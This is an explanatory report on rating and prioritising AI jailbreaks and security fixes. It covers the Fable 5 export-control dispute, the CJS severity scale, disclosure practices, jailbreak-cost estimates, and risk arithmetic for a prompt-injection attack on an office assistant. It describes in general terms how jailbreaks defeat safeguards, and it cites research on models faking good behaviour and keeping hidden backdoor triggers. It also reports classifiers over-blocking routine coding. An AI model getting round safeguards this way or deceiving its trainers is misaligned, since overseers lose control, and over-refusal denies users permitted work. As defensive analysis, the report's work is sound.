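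### One jailbreak and a suspended model

In June 2026 a disagreement about the severity of a single jailbreak took a leading model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went on general release, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

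After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. It had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that researchers at several other companies had also reported jailbreaks, and that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

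The administration stressed that the finding came from a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only verbal evidence. In *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* (Lyons, 2026), Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, says she was the only outside expert to read the research and that the supposed jailbreak was a three-word request to fix some code.

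Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. This is the best public evidence on the dispute, and it supports Anthropic's position. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the test covers only the outputs in Amazon's report. The same prompting technique might still have worked on more dangerous requests, although Anthropic says it exposed no capability unique to Mythos.

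The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks suspicious ones. It stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic says CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

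The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited use**, such as ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing and writing exploits. Professionals do this work every day, but Anthropic blocks it until it has better ways to tell who is asking.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic means to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
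- **Benign use**, such as debugging and installing patches, which the classifiers should allow.

No classifier perfectly separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests the safety margin. A wider margin catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that Fable 5 already had a wider margin than any earlier Claude model, and that users had complained about it. The new classifier makes the model refuse more requests during routine coding. According to the Resilient Cyber article, using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks also triggered the safeguards.

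Anthropic also uses the margin to sort jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers but only reaches requests inside the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a wide range. Anthropic classed the Amazon technique as minor. If that is right, the fix prevented very little harm and led to more refusals for programmers.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

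Anthropic concluded from the episode that developers and governments needed a common measure. In early July it published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The person who assesses a jailbreak scores it on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output speeds up even expert attackers | Existing tools can do the same |
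| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and types of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try, with little skill | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

The first and third axes, capability gain and ease of weaponisation, concern different kinds of skill. Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the output replaces. If the model produces ten candidate exploits and only an expert can tell which one works, the score drops because the attacker still needs the expert. Ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs to carry out the jailbreak once they have the instructions. A jailbreak that is very hard to carry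 out can still give excellent results.

The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores are. A simple sum would need an exception like this, because a well-known prompt that works every time on dozens of tasks would otherwise score points on the other three axes even if it gave attackers only information they could get from any scanner.

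Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack, like those in common tutorials, as CJS-0.

#### Ratings that change with time

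Another of Anthropic's examples uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw, the capability gain would have been large, because no other tool could find it. If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw, the capability gain is zero and so is the CJS level, because every scanner now detects it.

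This makes sense as a measure of how much danger the jailbreak adds, but it also means that a jailbreak's rating can fall without any fix as other companies' models catch up. If "existing tools" include rival models with weak safeguards, one careless developer lowers the ratings of jailbreaks in every other developer's models.

Discoverability can raise a weakness's rating after it has been reported. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher reports in confidence scores zero for discoverability, but it gets the maximum score if the researcher later publishes the technique. A team that uses the scale to schedule its work would therefore have to rescore its open findings from time to time.

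#### When the level can rise

The calculated level is a floor. The people assessing a jailbreak may raise it if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible grounds for doing so, and says there may be others:

- One of the outputs is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. This applies even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
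- No fix is possible in the near term, because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability of the model.
- The jailbreak combines with other open findings, and the combined risk is materially worse.

The last of these is the only part of the scale that covers attackers chaining weaknesses together. It lets assessors take chains into account but includes no method for finding them or deciding how far to raise the level.

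The scale does not measure the effort or side effects of a fix. Two jailbreaks can both be rated CJS-3 even if one takes an afternoon to block and the other takes three months and causes many requests to be refused. The second ground for raising a level does consider difficulty, but it moves a hard-to-fix jailbreak up the list, while a rule that divides risk by effort would move it down. Both approaches can be reasonable, because a jailbreak with no fix expected soon may need urgent attention from managers and some temporary protection, even if working on it is a poor use of the next engineer-week.

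Anthropic says it will use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. It specifies a response only for the most severe class, promising to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. Most reports will be much less severe, and the promise includes no response time for them.

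#### The scale applied to the Amazon report

If Anthropic's tests were sound, the Amazon technique gave little or no capability gain, since several weaker models could do the same work. It would have been rated at or near CJS-0, but it led to a government order and a new classifier within three weeks. Outside pressure gave it a much higher priority than the scale would have.

That may be an argument for the scale, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in a measure that would have supported its side. Resilient Cyber argues more generally that a scale owned by the companies it is used to judge will have trouble winning trust, and would prefer an independent standards group to run it. Amazon helped draft the scale, which is some reassurance because Amazon's researchers wrote the report that started the dispute.

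### Other ways to rate AI weaknesses

CNAS proposes four axes. Three are close to Anthropic's: how many requests the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can obtain the technique. The fourth, depth, has no direct counterpart in the CJS scale. It measures whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange, through a longer conversation, or throughout a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Greater depth can take attackers longer to achieve. According to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, which CNAS cites, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours but took days to extend it to agents' work.

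CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to take over the scoring. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and match the response to the risk. Responses could range from patching the one jailbreak, to broader changes to safeguards and identity checks for users, to cutting off public access. The proposal has no formula for choosing a response based on the four axes, so officials would still have to use their judgement. But in the Fable 5 dispute, testing other models at the start would have produced the central evidence before anyone had to act.

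The security organisation OWASP is developing a broader scheme, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It covers poisoned training data, manipulated models and misaligned agents as well as jailbreaks, and it starts with the risks of AI agents. A founding member of the project writes in Resilient Cyber that AIVSS is at version 0.8 and is the natural place for a jailbreak scale. AIVSS draws on SSVC's decision trees as well as on CVSS, so it may end up closer than the CJS scale to a rule for deciding what action to take.

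0DIN runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes tests that check a model's answer for particular dangerous details, and an answer that scores at least 70% on a test qualifies for submission. A separate score rates the severity of the technique from 0 to 10. These tests are more repeatable than an expert's opinion of "capability gain", but they can only detect details that someone thought to list.

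Red Hat's scheme has four levels and covers the kind of harm that jailbreak scales leave out. A flaw is rated critical if an attacker can easily use it to read or change other users' data, or to act with their privileges, without any user doing anything. It is rated important if a user has to do something first. Denial of service is rated moderate. So is stealing other users' data from the model, though this is hard to distinguish from the data access rated critical or important. Poisoning a model through fine-tuning is rated low. Unlike CJS, Red Hat does not change a rating when an exploit for the flaw appears.

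These schemes can rate the same attack very differently, as the planted email in the office assistant shows. Under Red Hat's definitions, it would probably be critical if the assistant reads incoming mail by itself, and important if the employee first has to ask for a summary. On the CJS scale it would probably be informational, because the attacker gets salary files but no new hacking ability. Neither rating is a mistake, because the CJS scale measures the harm someone could do to the world by misusing a model, while Red Hat's measures the harm an attacker could do to the model's users. If a company put both kinds of rating into one queue and sorted by level, the resulting order would be meaningless.

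In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the system grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. The industry may therefore be converging on one vocabulary, though the developers would still write it themselves.

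### Who decides how serious a report is?

People who report jailbreaks often complain about how developers rate and fix them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings, decide alone when to fix them and don't guarantee that they will act. Developers' grading rubrics are mostly private and differ between companies, so one company may give its top severity rating to a finding that barely interests another. Developers also like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing, which gives them a reason to give reports low severity ratings.

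Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, so he has seen these negotiations firsthand. He would also benefit if outside testers had more say. The article's evidence about disputes over severity comes from its two writers' own experience, and they don't say how many cases they have seen.

Their evidence about reporting channels is easier to check. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, both companies required researchers to apply to a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they had. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step help with a chemical weapon.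 He received only an automated reply.

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is much more open than its closed programme for biological and chemical risks. Anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers about it, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because a government had just shut a model down over a cyber jailbreak. They say pressure had also influenced the order of fixes.

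Google has said that disclosure programmes are unsuitable for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on the feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples. Both claims can be true, since a developer may be able to block a known technique within days and still need years to make a model robust in general. Either way, the feedback buttons are a weak substitute, because users can flag an answer but can't describe the method behind it, and they have no assurance that anyone will act.

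Confidentiality is also useful, because a jailbreak published before it is fixed can help attackers. The two writers accept this and object mainly to agreements with no end date. Developers are sometimes right to dispute a report's severity. In the Fable 5 case, the best-documented dispute of this kind, test results supported the developer's objection.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. A developer's leadership would have to approve any decision to override the expert, and published statistics would include these overrides. They eventually want an outside clearing house to grade reports, notify all affected developers at once and publish how often jailbreaks occur in each model, how severe they are and how long they take to fix. They compare it to CERT/CC, which has coordinated software disclosures since 1988. In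 July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process, but it depends on developers choosing to take part.

Figures on how long developers take to fix weaknesses would be the most useful for prioritisation. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer fixes severe jailbreaks sooner than mild ones, even if the developer publishes a severity scale.

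### What developers fix

Developers can't fix every jailbreak. According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't establish how hard a successful prompt is to find, and a safeguard can still be very useful if getting around it is slow and expensive.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks down into their basic components, built a toolkit that recombines them automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. The estimate assumes that the attacker uses this toolkit.

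| Model (July 2026) | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that works in every domain tested; $24 in cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

The prices at the top and bottom of the table differ by a factor of at least 240. Anyone could find some of the components that worked on the weaker models on public forums in about fifteen minutes. The prices are based on an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert who learned from each attempt could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

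The high figures are less solid than the low ones. FAR.AI found a jailbreak for $58, while "more than $14,000" is an estimate of what a search with its own toolkit would cost. Five days after the leaderboard appeared, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. Better methods can also quickly make such figures out of date. CNAS reports that Anthropic's defences withstood more than 1,700 hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak in tests reported in January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger automated method the following month, and in April the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours.

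The price also counts only what the attacker spends. A model that refused every request would top the leaderboard, because a wider safety margin improves a model's rank even when it makes the model less useful to ordinary users.

Every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known class of attack, and another developer's product already had a defence against it. FAR.AI used those defences to compile a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that any leading model should withstand. This suggests that developers who fall short could start by fixing the weaknesses their competitors have already fixed. They wouldn't need to agree on severity first, and the fixes are almost certainly feasible because competitors already use them.

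FAR.AI goes further and calls security "a choice, not a limit of technology". That is fair about the science, but it understates the work. FAR.AI reports that the strongest safeguards in the test took more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. A developer starting today can copy the design but still has to decide which layers to build first, because the standard doesn't specify an order.

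Some developers haven't blocked even published techniques. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) examined the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May. A published jailbreak for the previous model worked unchanged on the new one, and low-skilled attackers succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every domain tested. This jailbreak would have scored very high on discoverability and ease of weaponisation, so the developer's problem probably wasn't the lack of a good scale.

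Companies that build on these models inherit the weaknesses that developers don't fix, which is consistent with the low fix rate Cobalt found in AI applications. The company with the office assistant could switch to a model that costs more to jailbreak. That might make planted instructions less likely to work, although FAR.AI tested harmful requests from users, not instructions hidden in emails.

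## How much risk does a single fix remove?

The severity rule tells the office assistant's team to start with hardware keys. The team could instead estimate how likely a leak is with and without each fix, and start with the one that makes the biggest difference. That difference is the fix's marginal risk reduction:

marginal risk reduction = risk with the fixes already made − risk after adding one more

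Risk can mean the chance of harm or its expected size. For the office assistant, risk means the chance of at least one leak during the campaign, which is 0.455 before any fix.

The allow-list lowers the chance that the assistant can send data to an unapproved address from 0.9 to 0.1. The chance of a leak through the assistant falls to 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.048. The chance of a leak through the console stays at 0.04, so the overall chance is 1 − (0.952 × 0.96) = 0.086, which is 0.369 lower than without the allow-list. The same calculation works for the other four fixes.

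| Fix | Chance of its step, before and after | Chance of a leak afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-list for outbound messages (E) | 0.9 → 0.1 | 0.086 | 0.369 |
| Better email filter (F) | 0.5 → 0.1 | 0.234 | 0.221 |
| File separation (R) | 0.8 → 0.4 | 0.247 | 0.207 |
| Knowledge-base checks (K) | 0.2 → 0.02 | 0.393 | 0.062 |
| Hardware keys (C) | 0.05 → 0.005 | 0.434 | 0.020 |

Hardware keys drop from first place to last. The knowledge-base checks do little better, even though they reduce the risk at their own step by 90%, because an attacker who can't plant an instruction in the knowledge base can usually get one in by email.

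This ranking and the calculations below treat all leaks as equally harmful. If a leak through the console were eleven times as harmful as one through the assistant, hardware keys would narrowly rank first.

### How one fix changes the value of another

The reductions in the table hold only while the team has fixed nothing else. Once it has improved the email filter, the knowledge-base checks reduce the risk by 0.112 instead of 0.062. An attacker can get in through either email or the knowledge base, so checking the knowledge base achieves little while half of all planted emails get through. Once the improved filter lets only a tenth through, the knowledge base is the easier way in, and checking it removes nearly half of the remaining risk.

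The allow-list has the opposite effect on the filter, reducing its value from 0.221 to 0.025. Both act on the same chain. If the assistant can hardly ever send data out, few of the instructions that get in will lead to a leak, so keeping them out matters less.

The filter's value in the example is

(fall in F) × (1 − K) × R × E × (1 − C × L).

Before any other fix, this is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.96 = 0.221. Knowledge-base checks raise the factor 1 − K, and the allow-list divides E by nine. When steps are independent, a fix becomes more valuable if the team closes an alternative route to the same harm, and less valuable if the team blocks another step on the route it already blocks. In a more complex system, two steps may be alternatives on one path and both be required on another, so the team has to calculate the net effect.

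A team therefore can't add up the reductions in the table to find the effect of making two fixes. The separate reductions for the allow-list and the filter add up to 0.590, which is more than the total risk, but making both fixes removes 0.393. The reductions for the filter and the knowledge-base checks add up to 0.283, but making both removes 0.333.

The order changes too. If the team recalculates after every fix and always takes the largest remaining reduction, it gets this sequence:

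| Round | Fix chosen | Reduction | Chance of a leak afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow-list | 0.369 | 0.086 |
| 2 | Hardware keys | 0.034 | 0.052 |
| 3 | Email filter | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| 4 | Knowledge-base checks | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 5 | File separation | 0.005 | 0.009 |

Hardware keys move from last to second in the ranking because the console accounts for almost half of the remaining risk now that the assistant's outbound route is nearly closed. File separation drops from third to last because it protects against an attack chain that the other fixes have already weakened. This ranking doesn't account for the engineering time each fix takes, which can change the order again.

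### Importance measures

Reliability engineers have long ranked the parts of a plant by similar calculations, which they call importance measures. Each one compares the present risk with the risk if a particular step became certain or impossible. Three are enough to show how they differ, with H as the present chance of harm:

Birnbaum importance = H if the step is certain − H if it is impossible

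risk share = (H − H if the step is impossible) ÷ H

risk achievement worth = H if the step is certain ÷ H

| Step | Birnbaum importance | Risk share | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| F: planted email passes the filter | **0.553** | 0.61 | 1.61 |
| K: instruction planted in the knowledge base | 0.346 | 0.15 | 1.61 |
| R: assistant can read confidential files | 0.518 | **0.91** | 1.23 |
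| E: assistant can send data out | 0.461 | **0.91** | 1.10 |
| C: operator's credential stolen | 0.454 | 0.05 | **1.95** |
| L: nothing blocks bulk export | 0.028 | 0.05 | 1.01 |

Each column has a different winner.

Birnbaum importance, which Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed in 1969, is the rate at which the overall risk changes as one step's chance changes. Multiplying it by how much a fix lowers that chance gives the fix's marginal reduction, which is 0.553 × 0.4 = 0.221 for the filter and 0.461 × 0.8 = 0.369 for the allow-list. The allow-list removes more risk because it lowers its step's chance by twice as much, even though the overall risk is more sensitive to the filter's step.

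A step's own probability has no effect on its Birnbaum importance, so credential theft scores almost as high as sending data out, although it is 18 times less likely. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, say this may be a weakness. They recommend using the measure to decide which estimates to improve. An analyst can begin with rough guesses for every step, calculate the scores, and then look for better data on the steps that score highest.

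A step's risk share is the most risk that any fix to that step could remove. Reading files and sending data out have the same share, 0.91, because every leak through the assistant needs both. The share doesn't measure how close an available fix comes to that limit. Compared with a perfect fix to the same step, the allow-list removes about 89% as much risk, and file separation removes half as much.

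Haugen and Rausand call this share criticality importance. Many analysts call it Fussell–Vesely importance, but strictly that name belongs to a slightly different quantity. A minimal failure combination is a set of failures that is just enough to cause the harm. Fussell–Vesely importance is the chance, given that the harm has happened, that at least one such combination containing the step occurred. For the step of sending data out, it is 0.95, while criticality importance is 0.91. Fussell–Vesely importance is higher because it also counts campaigns in which the console would have leaked data anyway. The two measures are nearly equal when failures are rare, as in a nuclear plant.

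Risk achievement worth is the factor by which risk would rise if a step were certain to succeed. If attackers could always get an operator's login, the chance of a leak would rise from 0.455 to 0.886. The current protection against theft works well, so improving it would reduce risk only slightly, while letting it lapse would increase risk a lot. The assistant's ability to send data out has a risk achievement worth of only 1.10, because that step already succeeds nine times in ten and there is little protection to lose.

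Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) drew this distinction in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They recommended risk achievement worth for deciding where to concentrate maintenance and reliability checks, and risk reduction worth for choosing improvements. Risk reduction worth is H divided by the value H would have if the step were impossible, and it always ranks steps in the same order as the risk share. The office assistant's team could follow both recommendations by building the allow-list first and making sure that nobody relaxes the existing login rules in the meantime.

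#### Thresholds and groups in nuclear regulation

US nuclear plants have used these measures to sort equipment into categories that get stricter or looser treatment. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the NRC's chairman, describes one such scheme. A component went in the high category if its Fussell–Vesely importance was above 0.005 and its risk achievement worth was above 2. It also went there if the first measure alone exceeded 0.1 or the second alone exceeded 100.

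Those numbers don't suit an AI team's risks. Damage to a reactor core is so unlikely that losing one safeguard could make it a hundred times more likely. A leak from the office assistant is already 45.5% likely, so no step can have a risk achievement worth above 1 ÷ 0.455 = 2.2. Credential theft, at 1.95, would narrowly miss the first test.

The committee criticized the thresholds even for reactors. It called the choice of measure "somewhat arbitrary" and said nobody knew how the thresholds related to the frequency of core damage. It preferred to calculate each option's effect on that frequency directly (the marginal risk reduction), and saw importance measures as useful when that calculation is too hard.

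It also warned that a group of components can matter even when none of them matters individually. The office assistant's two entry routes have risk shares of 0.61 and 0.15, or 0.76 in total, but blocking both would remove 0.91 of the risk. Some plant operators had stopped using importance measures and looked instead for combinations of working equipment that prevent an accident. This approach is related to the minimal cut sets used in attack-graph analysis.

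### Failures with a common cause

All the calculations so far assume that steps succeed or fail independently. The NRC's glossary of risk terms defines a common-cause failure as a failure of two or more components "as a result of a single shared cause". In its example, bad fuel can keep two of a plant's emergency diesel generators from starting. A plugged radiator can keep one generator from starting and make another stop while running, which is still a common-cause failure although the symptoms differ.

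Suppose that a company passes every email through two filters, each of which misses 10% of planted instructions. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the instructions get past both. Now suppose that half of each filter's misses have a common cause, perhaps because the supplier trained both on the same examples. The shared 5% gets past both every time. Each filter also misses about 5% for reasons of its own, and those misses coincide only occasionally:

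0.05 + (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.0525

More than 5% gets through, over five times as much as if the filters failed independently. A third filter with the same blind spot would barely help, because it would miss the same 5%.

A less accurate filter can therefore be the better second layer. If the first filter misses 10% of instructions and the second misses 20% for unrelated reasons, only 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% get through both. This is also a reason to use the allow-list. It checks an address and doesn't interpret the message, so wording that fools an AI filter doesn't help an attacker get past the list.

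Shared misses raise the risk when an attacker has to beat both controls, but not when beating either one is enough. Suppose the team makes both of its entry fixes, and a planted instruction gets past the email filter with probability 0.1 and past the knowledge-base checks with probability 0.02. If the two are independent, at least one planted instruction gets in with probability 0.118. If every instruction that beats the knowledge-base checks would also beat the filter, that probability falls to 0.1.

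A team can measure how much two filters' misses overlap by running the same attacks through both. If each filter misses 100 of 1,000 attacks and the misses are independent, about ten attacks should get past both. If about 50 do, the second filter stops only about half of the attacks that the first one misses, rather than the 90% that its overall accuracy suggests.

### Do AI safeguards fail together?

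Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how much risk is removed by each method for training AI systems to behave safely. If ten methods each fail a tenth of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures coincide perfectly, all ten fail together a tenth of the time, so using all ten is no safer than using one. They knew of no earlier work devoted to how much such failures overlap.

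They compared seven methods against seven conditions under which a method might fail. Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into current training:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers;
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another AI supplies the ratings;
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.

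By their analysis, the same five conditions can make all three methods fail. AI capabilities might advance too far or too suddenly. A model might learn early in training to fake good behaviour. Later training on a narrow task might make it misbehave broadly. Judging an answer might be about as hard as producing one. A model might also behave well in training but dangerously in new situations. A company that used all three methods would therefore have three layers of protection with largely the same weaknesses.

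Other pairs of safety techniques share fewer weaknesses. Representation engineering adjusts a model's internal activity directly, and debate has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In Dung and Mai's table, only dangerous behaviour in new situations clearly threatens both.

The analysis is theoretical and its entries are mostly yes or no, so it can't supply a figure like the 5% in the calculation above. Two methods may be vulnerable to the same condition but fail on different occasions. The paper is also inconsistent about iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems. The text says the method may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table lists it as prone to neither.

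Some experimental evidence suggests that safeguards can fail from a common cause. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which three standard training methods, used together, failed to remove a hidden trigger for bad behaviour from a model. The universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found are also a common cause of failure, because one technique defeats a model's refusals across many kinds of request.

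Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a method with unusual failure modes to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. The filter that missed 20% shows why this can be right. But the advantage depends on how much the failures overlap, and nobody has published a figure for that overlap for most pairs of AI safeguards.

### Modelling an attack with and without AI

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, describes a six-stage method for making calculations like the office assistant's for real threats. The stages are to choose scenarios, break each into steps, estimate the risk without AI, choose measurements of AI capability, estimate how AI changes each part, and combine the results.

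For a deliberate attack, the risk is a product of four factors:

expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The model combines the chances of the steps as in the office assistant example. It adds a rule for techniques that exclude each other, such as when an attacker must choose between sending data out through a hidden channel and having an insider take it.

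Treating paths that share steps as independent overstates the chance of a leak. In the office assistant, the email path has a chance of 0.36 and the knowledge-base path 0.144, and both depend on the same two later steps. Combining them as independent paths gives 0.452 for a leak through the assistant, while calculating the shared steps once, as the methodology does, gives 0.432.

To estimate AI's effect, the researchers ask experts how likely an attacker with full access to an AI system is to succeed at this step if a certain benchmark task is the hardest the system can solve. The experts answer for about five levels of difficulty, giving a best guess and a range each time. A simulation then draws repeatedly from those ranges to produce a distribution for the total harm.

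*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Its most detailed example is a ransomware attack by an organised criminal group on a small or medium-sized company. The attack has nine uncertain steps, and the group must succeed at all of them.

| Step | Chance without AI | Chance with AI of October 2025 |
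|---|---|---|
| Get into a public-facing system | 60% | 66% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 61% |
| Gain higher privileges | 70% | 76% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 70% |
| Encrypt data and disable recovery | 80% | 82% |
| Four other steps | 85–90% each | Assumed not to change |

Without AI, the nine chances multiply to 6.4%. The researchers assume ten groups, each making 200 attacks a year, and about $0.8 million in damage per success, which comes to $102 million in damage a year. Using the most likely values with AI raises the product to about 10%. In the full simulation, 90% of results fall between 0.4% and 15%, with a peak at 1.6%, so the 10% figure is better for comparing steps than for forecasting attacks.

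The AI-assisted figures come from five experts simulated with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nine human experts estimated the same scenario, but not the other eight. The simulated experts' estimates for individual steps were within 6% of the human experts' estimates on average, but those for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. In some comparisons, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate.

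AI increased the estimated total harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The decreases in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, are doubtful. Murray and colleagues attribute them partly to simulated experts who thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the narrow ranges those experts gave, which excluded the high values that had raised the baseline average. The estimates also predate Project Glasswing by six months, so they probably understate what attackers can now do with AI.

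#### Sharing out the credit

When several factors rise together, the companion study uses Shapley values to divide the increase among them. This method from game theory averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have changed.

For the office assistant, the email filter removes 0.221 of risk if it is added before the allow-list and 0.025 if it is added after. Its Shapley value for the pair is the average of these, 0.123. The allow-list's is 0.270, and the two values add up to the 0.393 that the fixes remove together. Shapley values divide credit fairly but are a poor guide to the next fix, because a team that already has the allow-list will gain only 0.025 from the filter.

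The risk factors in the cyber models multiply, so the researchers work with logarithms, and each factor's Shapley value is the logarithm of its increase. With the most likely values above, running malicious code accounts for about two-fifths of AI's contribution to the ransomware group's chance of success.

Across the nine scenarios, AI helped most with running code, getting in and causing the final damage. Part of this pattern comes from the study's design, because the researchers saved the experts' time by not asking about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. Those steps had almost no chance of appearing important.

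### Where the models would send scarce effort

Murray and colleagues propose that defenders use the models to find the bottlenecks in each type of attack and concentrate on them. The companion study adds that security teams could prioritize the steps where AI helps attackers most.

That advice needs qualifying when an attacker must complete every step in a chain, because every step then has a risk share of 100%, and halving any step's chance of success halves the chance of the attack. The bottleneck is the step that attackers find hardest, which in the ransomware example is running malicious code. If AI made that step certain, the attack would succeed twice as often, so the step's risk achievement worth is 2. This is a strong reason to keep existing defences there from weakening, but not yet a reason to make the next improvement there.

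To decide what to fix first, a team also needs to know how much each available fix would lower an attacker's chance of success at each step. Suppose one control would lower the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 40%, and another would lower the chance of communicating with the hacked machines from 90% to 30%. The first would prevent a fifth of otherwise successful attacks and the second would prevent two-thirds, even though communication is not the bottleneck.

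The case for fixing bottlenecks first is stronger when one AI capability opens several attack paths. The methodology suggests focusing on that capability, and a fix there would reduce the risk on every path that depends on it.

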